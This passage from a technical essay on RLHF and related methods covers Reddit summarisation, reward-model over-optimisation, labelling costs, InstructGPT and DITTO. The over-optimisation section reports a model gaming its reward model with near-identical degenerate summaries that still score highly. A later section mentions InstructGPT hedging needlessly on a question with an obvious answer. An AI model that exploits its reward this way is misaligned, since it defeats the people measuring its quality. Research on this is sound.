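|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |
| T5, an 11-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on news | 316 | 5.92 |
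| The news sites' own highlights | 314 | 5.54 |
| 6.7B model, supervised on news highlights | 300 | 5.40 |
| 6.7B model, Reddit summaries and feedback | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B model, pretrained only | 142 | 4.60 |
| 6.7B model, supervised on Reddit summaries | 127 | 4.41 |

At summarizing news, the feedback model came close to a model of the same size that had trained on news, though its summaries were little more than half as long. The model trained with SFT on Reddit summaries was slightly worse at news than the pretrained model, which had examples of good summaries in its prompt. It seems that the feedback model learned something about summaries in general from the labelers' judgements, while the SFT model learned a style that suited Reddit.

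Stiennon and colleagues suggest that the feedback model would do even better if it wrote longer summaries, because its ratings rose with length. This is an extrapolation, since a 300-character summary would be about four standard deviations longer than the model's average.

In the top row of the table, a program that copies the first three sentences of a news article beat the professionally written highlights used as fine-tuning targets. The researchers looked at 20 cases in which labelers strongly preferred the copied sentences. In 13 of them the highlights left out a key point, often because the writer assumed that readers had seen the headline, and in 10 they contained information that wasn't in the article. Those highlights worked on the news site, but they make poor targets because the model gets the article without the headline. SFT then trains it to omit the main point or add facts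 that aren't in the article.

### When more optimisation makes summaries worse

Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models against an earlier reward model, weakening the KL penalty to let them move further from the supervised model. Labelers liked the summaries more at first, then less, even though the reward model predicted continued improvement. Eventually, higher scores went with worse summaries.

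The most heavily optimised model, about 250 nats from the supervised one, wrote nearly the same strange paragraph for every post. Its summary of a post by a man who wants to learn gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees" and ends with an obscene plea for help. For posts about a broken fridge and an unpaid share of the rent, it wrote much the same complaint about a stubborn landlord or roommate. The summaries still roughly match their posts, which may be why they score well. The labelers had presumably never compared anything like them, so the reward model had no examples showing that they are bad.

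Researchers call this over-optimisation. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Measuring over-optimisation with human labellers is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced them with a large "gold" reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and checked the results with the gold one.

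They used two methods of optimisation, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the software keeps the one with the highest score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score then follows

best-of-n: d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

where a and b depend on the reward model and the method. Both curves rise and then fall. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak of the first at d = a/2b, and twice that distance brings the model back to where it started. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, for instance, best-of-n does the most good at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers, and all of the gain has gone by d = 5. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully with up to 60,000.

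Gold scores could go higher when the reward model was larger or trained on more comparisons. But the effect of adding comparisons was less regular than the effect of size, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues did not identify an explicit law for it. A developer therefore can't easily calculate how many comparisons would make a given amount of optimisation safe.

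Gao and colleagues also found that the KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. At the same distance from the starting model, runs with the penalty scored higher than runs without it on the small reward model, but not on the gold model. They warn that this could depend on their training settings. Their gold model always labels a given pair the same way, so the experiment leaves out the disagreements that make real comparisons noisy.

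Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that don't use one, such as direct preference optimization. The formula used for reinforcement learning also fit these methods' win rates well, as judged by GPT-4. Correcting for length did not eliminate the decline and may have made it worse.

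### Likelihood as a measure of quality

SFT raises the probability of good examples, so the resulting model might also give better summaries a higher probability. Stiennon and colleagues tested this on pairs of summaries, with both summaries in a pair coming from the same model, by checking how often various measures agreed with a labeler's choice. One measure, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary.

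| Measure | Pairs from the 1.3B supervised model | Pairs from the 6.7B supervised model | Pairs from the 6.7B feedback model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another labeler's choice | 69% | 71% | 60% |
| Score from the 6.7B reward model | 71% | 70% | 62% |
| Log probability under the 6.7B supervised model | 62% | 54% | 47% |
| Overlap with the Reddit user's summary (ROUGE) | 58% | 57% | 50% |
| Length, preferring the longer summary | 54% | 57% | 56% |

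On pairs of summaries from the feedback model, log probability predicted labelers' choices no better than chance, while the reward model agreed with labelers 62% of the time. Two labelers agreed with each other only 60% of the time on such pairs, so the reward model agreed with a labeler about as often as another labeler did.

Length is again part of the problem. On the feedback model's pairs, log probability favoured the shorter summary about 70% of the time, while labelers favoured the longer one 56% of the time. If length were the only link between the two, they would agree on 0.30 × 0.56 + 0.70 × 0.44 of the pairs, or 48%. They actually agreed on 47%, so log probability apparently contained no other information about quality. The same calculation for the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model also gives 48%, but the actual agreement was 62%.

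The supervised model's probabilities are therefore a weak guide to quality when many of the summaries are clumsy, and they stop helping once the summaries are all fairly good. This is probably because the summaries then differ in what they include, and the model learned what to include from Reddit users who often left things out. A model trained on better summaries might give more useful probabilities.

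The reward model had faults too. When people edited a summary to improve it, the reward model scored the edited version higher 83% of the time, about as often as other people preferred it. When the improvement made the summary shorter, the reward model scored it higher only about two thirds of the time, while people preferred it about three quarters of the time. A smaller version of the model often gave higher scores to summaries with "What should I do?" added at the end, even for posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. Relationship posts usually do ask for advice, so the model had probably learned from them that good summaries end with a question.

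### What 64,832 comparisons cost

The training comparisons took thousands of hours of labelers' time. If that means at least 2,000 hours, each comparison took nearly two minutes on average, far longer than the few seconds it took to compare clips of a robot. For each comparison, labelers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the post, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. Then they read the post and rated their preference on a nine-point scale of confidence.

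The researchers hired labelers through a freelancing site and two labelling companies, paid them by the hour, and gave them training that included immediate feedback on some comparisons. Labelers who were too slow or disagreed with the researchers too often didn't pass. During the project the team answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and video calls, and dismissed the worst performers. The team took these steps because in OpenAI's earlier GPT-2 experiment, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the labelers who rewarded copying had also often disagreed with the researchers.

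With this help, labelers agreed with the researchers on an estimated 73% of the training comparisons and with each other on 72%. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest pairs to 85% for the best labelers on the easiest. On one set of summaries that the researchers also judged, labelers agreed with them 77% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other on only 73% of that set, so better training could not have raised agreement by much.

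Some of the disagreement probably came from oversights rather than differences in taste. When researchers discussed their comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%, though some may have simply given in to their colleagues. Taking the majority view of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, about the gain expected if each pair had a right answer and everyone made mistakes independently. The team still collected only one opinion on most pairs, because collecting three on each would have covered a third as many pairs for the same cost.

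Leaving out the less confident judgements, or those of the less reliable labelers, generally made the reward model worse, so even noisy comparisons were worth having. But returns diminished. Between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, each doubling of the data raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points. Gao and colleagues found that fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly helped, and that going over the same comparisons four times did not work as well as collecting four times as many.

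*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models, estimates that each human comparison took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost between $0.10 and $0.70. At those rates, Stiennon and colleagues' 64,832 comparisons would cost between about $6,500 and $45,000. The Skywork developers gained almost nothing from adding 12 million unchecked comparisons.

### The demonstrations nobody collected

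The main weakness, which Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged, is that they did not spend a similar amount of labelers' time on high-quality demonstrations and fine-tune a model on those. They wrote that a fair comparison would have required this, but they called it "prohibitively expensive" and left it for later work.

An equal-effort baseline costs, by definition, about as much as the comparisons did, so the problem was that it would have roughly doubled the bill, not that writing summaries costs far more than comparing them. In the team's later work, labelers took about 6.5 minutes to read and summarise a passage from a book. At that speed, 2,000 hours would have produced about 18,000 summaries, and probably more, since a Reddit post needs only a sentence or two. That is far fewer than the 123,169 free ones, but each would have followed the researchers' definition of a good summary.

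Without this baseline, several explanations of the feedback model's success remain open. Comparisons may be a better use of labelers' time than demonstrations. The feedback model may also have won because its training used thousands of hours of paid human work, while the supervised model's used none. Or it may have had an advantage because the labelers judged the final summaries by the same criteria they had used for the training comparisons, and the Reddit users had never seen those criteria. Someone writing for fellow forum members may want a joke or a provocative question, and can assume that readers will scroll up for the details.

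The experiment therefore shows that comparisons can improve a model that has already had SFT, to the point where the people who made the comparisons prefer its summaries to the SFT targets. It doesn't show that comparisons work better than equally careful demonstrations. It also provides little evidence about whether comparing summaries is easier than writing them, because no labeler wrote summaries for the training data, which leaves no measure of writing time or quality.

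It also doesn't show that comparisons can replace demonstrations, because every feedback model started from a supervised one. The 2019 experiment included reinforcement learning without the reference summaries. This scored lower than SFT on overlap with those summaries, and combining the two scored highest. That measure favours models trained on the references, so the result isn't strong evidence against using comparisons alone.

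### Later attempts to fill the gap

A year later, Wu and colleagues supplied the missing baseline with an experiment on book passages, which they say they ran partly because many Reddit summaries were poor. Their trained labelers also wrote the demonstrations, so the results suggest that comparisons still have an advantage when the demonstrations are good, at least once a model has thousands of demonstrations.

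The other result, that the model beat the human summaries, did not carry over to whole books. When Wu and colleagues had labelers read and summarise books, the best models' summaries were still much worse on average than the labelers'. A book is much harder for a model to summarise than a Reddit post, so this doesn't prove that better references would have reversed the Reddit result. But it suggests that the human summaries on Reddit were a low standard to beat, since they were hasty lines at the end of posts.

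*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested the effect of target quality more directly. People described in words what was wrong with a model's summaries, the model rewrote them, and the researchers fine-tuned on the best rewrites. Evaluators preferred the resulting model's summaries to human ones 51% of the time, against 44% for a model fine-tuned on the original summaries. When evaluators compared the two models directly, they preferred the one trained on rewrites 57% of the time. The margins of error are about five points and the method used only 100 pieces of written feedback, so the effect may be small, but it is further evidence that better targets make SFT more competitive.

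*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the original results on the same Reddit data, using openly available models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and GPT-3.5 as the judge. This makes it unlikely that the gains depended on OpenAI's particular models or labelers, but the supervised targets were still the Reddit users' summaries, not newly collected demonstrations.

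The same is true of Raghavendra and colleagues, whose experiments on dividing a budget between targets and comparisons included this task. They do cite prices for human work from two separate projects: $0.50 to $1.00 for a written example and $0.67 for a comparison. These prices may not apply here, because the two projects involved different tasks and the price of a short example is a poor guide to the price of a careful summary. If they did apply, written summaries would cost at most about one and a half times as much as comparisons, and the missing baseline would look quite affordable.

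Banerjee and colleagues tested human comparisons against ones generated by a language model. For summarisation, the human comparisons came from the 2020 collection. In both cases, they first fine-tuned on the winning summaries and then trained on the comparisons. In another language model's evaluation, even models trained on $13,000 worth of human comparisons did worse than those trained on a few hundred dollars' worth of generated ones. Here too, neither approach used summaries that labelers had written as demonstrations.

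One of their models, Qwen-2.5-7B, could summarise fairly well before any fine-tuning. Its summaries beat the ones people had preferred in the 2020 data 41% of the time. Training on 230 of the human comparisons and their winning summaries cut this to 20%, and it took about 6,000 to recover the starting win rate. The researchers suggest that a small fine-tuning set can damage an ability before there is enough data to improve it. Two other models, which could barely summarise at first, showed no early drop.

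## InstructGPT: written targets, ranked answers and prompts with no label

The Reddit experiments covered one task, and labelers wrote no targets for them. For InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 meant to follow all kinds of instructions, OpenAI hired about 40 labelers to write targets and judge answers. Ouyang and colleagues also trained it on about 31,000 prompts for which labelers supplied neither targets nor judgments.

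### One prompt, three datasets

One of the paper's sample prompts is "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career." Each dataset uses a prompt like this differently. In the SFT dataset, a labeler writes five ideas, which become the target. In the reward-model dataset, language models write four to nine lists, and a labeler ranks them from best to worst. In the reinforcement learning dataset, the model in training writes a list and the reward model scores it, and no labeler sees the prompt or the list.

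| Dataset | Training prompts | Share of prompts from customers | What labelers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11% | One target per prompt |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 80% | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers per prompt |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 100% | Nothing |

The customers had been trying early InstructGPT models in the Playground, a web page for experimenting with OpenAI's models. Customers rarely wrote instructions for the original GPT-3 because it didn't follow them well, so labelers had to write both the prompts and the targets for the first InstructGPT model.

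Some of these prompts came in batches. A labeler wrote one instruction, such as labeling the sentiment of a tweet, along with several tweets and their labels. The software then made a training prompt for each tweet, using the others as worked examples. One instruction with five tweets gave five prompts and five targets, so the 12,725 prompts covered fewer than 12,725 separate tasks.

Half of the targets for labelers' own prompts were 18 tokens or shorter, and half of those for customers' prompts were 39 or shorter. Multiplying the average lengths by the number of targets gives a total of about 620,000 tokens, including the validation set. LIMA's thousand pairs contained about 750,000 tokens.

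### How good the written targets were

OpenAI screened candidates for the labeling work on both writing and judging. It checked how closely their rankings of answers and their flagging of sensitive texts matched its researchers', and it graded their replies to delicate prompts. The cut-offs were roughly 75% agreement and six out of seven for writing. The labelers who passed agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons.

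Ouyang and colleagues reprint five of the written targets, which they chose from 15 to show a range of tasks. One prompt asks for a shopping list based on a recipe for stuffed zucchini. The labeler listed only the nine ingredients. InstructGPT began with baking instructions and then made up quantities, including eight zucchini and a pound of beef. Another prompt asks what statement Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dictated to her granddaughter. The labeler quoted it correctly, while InstructGPT misquoted it as a plea to the president not to replace her before his term ended.

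The labelers made mistakes too. One was asked for a negative trend in a job market report and wrote that jobless claims had risen from 860,000 to 870,000, but the earlier figure in the report was 866,000.

Five examples are too few to establish an average, but the labelers' answers here seem at least as good as the finished model's. Llama 2's developers later moved away from written targets, partly because their model already wrote about as well as their labelers. These examples don't suggest that InstructGPT had reached that level.

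### Up to 36 pairs from one reading

A labeler who ranks K answers compares every pair among them, which gives K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, or 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. The labeler has to read the prompt only once. Over the whole dataset, the rankings give between 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus ties, which the researchers dropped.

Before ranking all the answers to a prompt, the labelers rated each answer from one to seven and answered several yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. Labeling nine answers this way must therefore have taken far longer than making one quick choice between two.

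The pairs also carry less information than the same number of independent comparisons. If a labeler ranks A above B and B above C, A must also rank above C. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a ranking without ties carries at most 18.5 bits, about half the 36 bits that 36 independent comparisons could carry. For four answers, the limit is 4.6 bits, compared with 6 for independent comparisons.

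At first the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. Because of these dependencies, the reward model overfit after a single pass, learning details of the training pairs that didn't help with new ones. With nine answers to a prompt, each answer appears in eight pairs, so one pass can train the model on the same answer eight times.

Their solution was to keep all the pairs from one prompt together and average the loss over them:

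loss = −[2 / K(K − 1)] Σ log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

The sum runs over every pair in the ranking. Suppose four answers, which form six pairs, start with equal scores. Each pair pushes its winner up and its loser down by 0.5, and averaging divides each push by six. The best answer wins all three of its pairs, so its total push is 3 × 0.5 / 6 = 0.25. The second wins two and loses one, for a push of 0.08. The third and fourth get −0.08 and −0.25. The whole ranking produces a single update, and averaging over the pairs keeps prompts with more answers from counting for more.

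This stopped the overfitting and greatly improved the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons. It also took less computation, because the model processed each answer only once. The 33,207 prompts are probably a better measure of how much evidence the reward model had than the hundreds of thousands of pairs.

### Worse at predicting targets, better at answering

The SFT model trained on its written targets for 16 epochs, or passes through the data. Its loss on held-out targets began to rise after the first epoch, which is usually a sign to stop training. But further epochs kept raising both the reward model's scores for the answers and people's ratings of them. LIMA's developers later saw the same pattern.

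This is possible because the loss measures only the probability the model assigns to one particular answer. Suppose the held-out target for the Australia question is "The capital is Canberra". With more training, the probability of this sentence might fall from 10% to 1% because the model now usually answers "It is Canberra" instead, and the loss would rise from 2.3 to 4.6 nats. If the probability of a wrong answer fell from 30% to 5% at the same time, users would still be much better off.

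Ouyang and colleagues therefore used the reward model to choose which version of the SFT model to keep, so their SFT baseline benefited a little from the labelers' rankings even though it was trained only on demonstrations.

### Training on a prompt with no target

For the last stage, the researchers started from a different supervised model, which had gone through the demonstrations twice with some pretraining text mixed in. They trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. Leaving out the KL penalty and PPO's limit on the size of each update, the difference from SFT is roughly this:

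SFT: loss = −log π(y\* | x), where y\* is the labeler's target

reinforcement learning: loss = −A log π(y | x), where y is the model's own answer

A is the answer's score minus the score expected for that prompt, which another network estimates. Suppose the model writes a list of career ideas that scores 1.2 when the expected score is 0.8. A is then 0.4, and the update makes the list more probable, using 0.4 times the gradient that SFT would use if the list were a target. If the list scored 0.5, A would be −0.3 and the update would make it less probable.

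Training ran for 256,000 episodes, each consisting of one prompt, one answer and one score. It therefore used each of the 31,144 prompts about eight times, and the model could write a different answer each time. If labelers had ranked these answers in groups of nine, they would have done more than 28,000 extra rankings.

This approach depends on the reward model's scores being roughly right for prompts and answers that no labeler has seen. The researchers got encouraging results when they tested reward models on new labelers, rather than new prompts. They split the labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the preferences of labelers in the four training groups and 69.6% of those in the fifth.

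A reward model can also generalise incorrectly. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict the result because too many factors were involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened because they told labelers to reward humility about uncertain claims. The reward model may have learned to give hedged answers high scores in general, and reinforcement learning would then have trained InstructGPT to hedge even on questions with obvious answers. A labeler writing a target for the cannonball question would probably have written that the pumpkin explodes.

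### Comparisons without a scorer

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no separate reward model, can't use unlabelled prompts in its basic form because its loss requires a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt. A developer who switches from SFT to DPO still needs a label for every training prompt, but the label is a comparison instead of a target response.

InstructGPT's last stage therefore saves labeling work because its scorer works on new prompts, not because of comparisons as such. Comparisons are a good way to train a scorer, but a developer could also train one on ratings, or have a language model judge answers against written principles. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) calculates the reward from token probabilities, with no preference labels. The Reddit results are a reason for some caution about this, since the supervised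 model's log probability stopped predicting labelers' choices once the summaries were fairly good.

DPO can regain the advantage if something else labels the new pairs. Rafailov and colleagues left open whether a model trained with DPO could label answers to unlabelled prompts itself. *D2PO* (2024) uses a separate evaluation model to label fresh answers, and keeps training it so that its labels stay accurate as the language model changes. *COPR* (2023) hid the human preferences for part of a dataset and used a learned scorer to rank those answers instead. The resulting model did better than one trained on all the human labels, possibly because the scorer smoothed out some of the labellers' inconsistencies. However, this was an easy test of generalisation because the prompts and answers came from the same collection as the labelled ones.

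"Unlabelled" prompts sometimes come with answers. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), researchers ran RLHF on 1.25 million prompts without any human annotators, but their dataset paired each prompt with a reference answer. This saves people's time but still requires something close to a target for every prompt.

Extra prompts also give the language model more chances to drift towards answers unlike any that labelers compared. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) traces this problem to training the reward model on a fixed set of comparisons. Having plenty of prompts did not stop the Reddit model from ending up writing about stubborn landlords.

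### How much extra prompts are worth

We can't tell from InstructGPT's results how much the unlabelled prompts contributed. Ouyang and colleagues found that training their smallest model for more than 256,000 episodes didn't help, but they left it to later work to test whether a larger number of distinct prompts would.

Li, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Policy Optimization in RLHF*, tried to isolate the effect in a much simpler setting called a contextual bandit. A program sees a situation, picks one of a few actions and gets a reward. The situation corresponds to a prompt and the action to an answer. They compared three ways of using the same small set of preferences:

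- DPO, which trains only on the labelled pairs;
- a reward model that scores every possible action in the labelled situations;
- the same reward model applied to new situations with no labels.

Their analysis divides the possible error into three parts. Let ε_r be the largest error in the learned reward, ε_s the error from having only a limited sample of situations, and ε_a the error from considering only the actions in the labelled pairs. Without a KL penalty, the shortfall from the best possible reward is at most

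2ε_r + 2ε_s with the reward model

2ε_r + 2ε_s + 2ε_a when training only on the labelled pairs

Scoring new actions removes ε_a, and adding new situations reduces ε_s. Neither reduces ε_r, so extra prompts can't correct a mistaken reward model. These are upper limits, so the real shortfall could be well below them in either case.

The size of the benefit varies across the experiments. The table gives the average shortfall, so lower is better. In the two linear tasks, a simple formula computes the reward from two features of the situation. The program that chooses the actions gets either the same features as the reward model or different ones. In the neural task, a small neural network determines the reward.

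| Task | Labelled pairs | DPO | Reward model, same situations | Reward model, ten times as many new situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, same features | 20 | 0.087 | 0.069 | 0.065 |
| Linear, different features | 20 | 0.487 | 0.283 | 0.269 |
| Neural | 50 | 0.435 | 0.323 | 0.186 |

In the linear tasks, nearly all the improvement came from scoring new actions in the old situations, but in the neural task, new situations mattered more than new actions. A likely reason is that each linear situation is a single number between 0 and 1, and 20 examples cover that range quite well. Each neural situation consists of 50 numbers, and 50 examples cover very little of that space. Prompts are more like the neural case, since no set of 33,000 comes close to covering what people ask.

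In the neural task, most of the gain came from the first new situations added. The shortfall fell to 0.197 with twice as many new situations as labelled pairs, and to 0.186 with ten times as many. At some point, errors in the learned reward presumably become the main obstacle. InstructGPT used slightly fewer unlabelled prompts than ranked ones, so on this evidence it might have gained from more unlabelled prompts.

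But these tasks had only four or ten possible actions, and the program could consider all of them exactly. A language model can write vastly more answers and tries only a few. Li, Xu and Yu did not test language models in these experiments, so their results are more useful for explaining how extra prompts can help than for predicting how much.

### Results on customers' prompts

The researchers tested the models on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. Labelers compared each model's answers with those from the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 of the same size on FLAN's rewritten datasets and on T0, a similar collection.

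| Model, 175 billion parameters | Fine-tuning | How often labelers preferred it to the SFT model |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Demonstrations, then reinforcement learning | 73.4% |
| GPT-3 with FLAN data | About 900,000 examples from existing datasets | 29.8% |
| GPT-3 with T0 data | About 900,000 examples from existing datasets | 26.8% |

The two lower rows compare sources of targets, without reinforcement learning. A model trained on about 13,000 targets written for the purpose beat models trained on about 900,000 converted ones roughly 70% of the time. FLAN had done very well on researchers' tests of new tasks, but on customers' prompts the models trained on converted targets were only about as good as GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt.

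Ouyang and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that public datasets lean towards tasks that software can mark automatically, such as classification and answering questions. These made up about 18% of customers' prompts, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%. The second is that public datasets contain a narrower range of inputs than real users send. Both are plausible, but an overall win rate can't distinguish between them. A breakdown by task would help, because if the first explanation is right, the FLAN model should lose much less often on classification.

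InstructGPT also beat the FLAN and T0 models in 78% and 79% of direct comparisons. If the Bradley–Terry rule, which turns comparisons into scores, described labelers' choices exactly, the win rates against the SFT model would imply 87% and 88%. The rule is evidently only an approximation, even for overall win rates.

Performance improved on customers' prompts but got worse on some other tasks. The table shows scores on public tests without examples in the prompt, again for models with 175 billion parameters.

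| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO alone | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuADv2) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| Questions that need counting or arithmetic (DROP) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| Translating French into English | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

Training with PPO alone lowered every score. The researchers reversed much of the drop by continuing to train on ordinary pretraining text alongside the scored answers, and they called the resulting model InstructGPT. Making the KL penalty up to 100 times stronger didn't fully reverse the drop.

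Human raters found that InstructGPT improved only slightly over GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. An automatic judge rated 69% of InstructGPT's answers both true and informative, compared with 27% for the SFT model, but two of TruthfulQA's creators pointed out that the automatic scores overstated the gains, according to the paper's acknowledgements.

### Why 73.4% doesn't settle the question

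Labelers clearly preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model. But InstructGPT also started from demonstrations and then received a great deal more of almost everything.

| | SFT model | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with written targets | 12,725 | 12,725 |
| Prompts with ranked answers | Used only to choose the best version | 33,207 |
| Prompts with no label | 0 | 31,144 |
| Customers' prompts in training | 1,430 | Up to about 59,000 |
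| Training compute in petaflop/s-days | 4.9 | 60 |

A petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a computer that performs a thousand trillion operations per second. The large difference in compute is probably not the main problem. The researchers had already searched for the best number of epochs for SFT, so training longer on the same targets would be unlikely to close the gap.

The difference in prompts is harder to dismiss. The test used customers' prompts, which made up only 11% of the SFT model's training data. Labelers wrote the rest, many in the batch format with worked examples. InstructGPT trained on far more prompts like those in the test, so some of its advantage may come from that exposure rather than from the kind of feedback it received. But tens of thousands of realistic prompts are much easier to collect when nobody has to write answers to them, which is also part of the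 practical case for a reward model.

The remaining difference is the labelers' work on 33,207 rankings. As with the Reddit summaries, the missing baseline is an SFT model trained on extra targets that took as long to write as the rankings took to make. The typical target for a customer's prompt was only 39 tokens long, and a labeler could perhaps write one in the time it takes to read, rate and rank up to nine answers. If labelers had written one new target in place of each ranking, the SFT model would have had about 46,000 targets, most of them for real customers' prompts.

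Ouyang and colleagues write that comparisons are "not necessarily the most efficient way of providing an alignment signal", and suggest that labelers could instead edit a model's answers or write criticisms of them. An edited answer can serve directly as an SFT target, and the labeler doesn't have to write it from scratch.

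## One person's writing style: a few demonstrations against many comparisons

A person who wants a model to write emails in their own style can't hire 40 labelers to rank answers, because only that person knows what sounds right, and they won't want to make tens of thousands of comparisons themselves. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) uses a handful of demonstrations from the user instead.

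The DITTO method assumes that each demonstration is better than whatever the model writes for the same prompt, so it can produce comparisons without a person having to compare answers. The demonstrations can be old emails, new ones, or edited versions of a model's drafts.

### One email through the loop

In the paper's user study, one prompt asked for an email to a friend about a recent film. GPT-4's draft hoped the friend was doing well and praised *Inception* as a mind-bending thriller. The participant threw this out and wrote a breathless message with the subject line "WTF even happens in Tenet?" DITTO uses such an email as follows:

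1. The software fine-tunes the model briefly on the demonstrations and stops when the loss is near 1 nat per token. The model then gives a typical target token a probability of about 0.37, so it hasn't memorised the emails.
2. The model writes ten emails of its own for the prompt.
3. The software pairs each of the ten with the participant's email and marks the participant's as the winner.
4. DPO trains the model on these pairs.
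5. After ten updates, the model writes ten new emails and the software returns to step 3.

After several rounds of sampling, about 70% of the training pairs compare a demonstration with the current model's emails, and 20% compare one with emails from earlier rounds. The other 10% compare a newer sample with an older one, on the assumption that the model is improving. Seven demonstrations and four rounds give 280 possible pairs with a demonstration and 4,200 without.

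DPO gets its reward by rearranging the formula for the ideal model under a KL penalty:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Here π_ref is the model after step 1, which stays fixed. Z(x) is the same for both emails, so it cancels when DPO puts the difference between their rewards into the usual loss for comparisons. With d for the demonstration and s for the model's sample, this gives

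loss = −log σ(β log [π(d | x) / π_ref(d | x)] − β log [π(s | x) / π_ref(s | x)])

At first π equals π_ref, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training raises the log probability of the *Tenet* email by 6 nats and lowers a sample's by 10. With β = 0.05, as in the experiments, the difference in reward is 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.37.

SFT on the *Tenet* email corrects the model only at positions in that email, while DITTO also corrects it on text the model generates. If the model opens with "I hope you're doing well", DITTO lowers the probability of that opening and of the stock phrases that follow it, though the participant never wrote any of them.

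The loss treats the demonstration as the better answer in every pair, though this needs to be true only on average. For style this is fairly safe, since no other text matches a person's style better than their own writing. Shaikh and colleagues also prove that DITTO can surpass the demonstrator under certain conditions. But they define the demonstrator as someone who earns the highest possible average reward, so the model could surpass only a set of demonstrations that fell below that person's usual standard.

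### Seven texts from each of 20 authors

The main experiments used emails and blog posts by ten students and news articles by ten journalists. For each author, the researchers trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B, a model that already followed instructions, on seven of that author's texts. GPT-4 was then given a real text by the author and chose which of two generated texts was more like it.

| Method | Win rate, students | Win rate, journalists |
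|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% |
| SFT on the seven texts | 56.8% | 73.9% |
| SPIN, an earlier self-play method | 51.6% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4 with the seven texts in its prompt | 63.9% | 53.7% |
| Mistral 7B with the seven texts in its prompt | 46.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4 with no examples | 31.9% | 19.4% |
| Mistral 7B with no examples | 27.3% | 18.1% |

Each figure is an average over comparisons with the other six methods, so it doesn't show how often DITTO beat SFT directly. SFT's win rate was 18% for one student and 86% for another, while DITTO's stayed between 58% and 82% for all ten students. So part of DITTO's advantage is that it rarely fails badly. DITTO's lead over GPT-4 with examples was not statistically significant for the students.

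GPT-4 was decent at recognizing authorship. Given two students' texts on the same topic and other writing by one of them, it picked that student's text 82% of the time. This version of GPT-4 dates from June 2023, and current models may well imitate examples better. However, *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) still reports that models struggle to imitate everyday authors' styles from a few samples in a prompt.

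SPIN also compares demonstrations with the model's own samples, but it was designed for thousands of demonstrations, and it updates the reference model π_ref in every round. When Shaikh and colleagues updated π_ref in every round of DITTO, its win rate on the students' texts fell from 70.1% to 45.8%. Drawing all the samples at the start instead lowered it to 57.3%. Leaving out the comparisons between newer and older samples lowered it by only two points, so DITTO's win rate depends little on the questionable assumption that each round improves on the last.

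Most of the benefit of extra demonstrations came from the first few. Compared with one demonstration, three improved the win rate by 11.9% and seven by 15.4%. Training on seven took 15 minutes, compared with two minutes for SFT. It also damaged other abilities, and one student's model fell from 31% to 13% on a programming test. The researchers avoided this by switching off the small set of extra trained parameters for unrelated requests.

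### Writers judge the results

Sixteen people, many of them PhD students used to prompting models, then tried DITTO on their own emails. Each chose four tasks and, for two of them, supplied two demonstrations per task. They could start from a GPT-4 draft, and typically changed nearly half of it. For the other two tasks, they compared emails from five methods without knowing which method had produced each one.

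DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons and SFT won 55.5%. GPT-4 won 51.6% with the demonstrations in its prompt, 46.9% with instructions that participants had written and refined, and 27.3% with neither. Showing GPT-4 four emails therefore worked at least as well as having participants describe the style they wanted.

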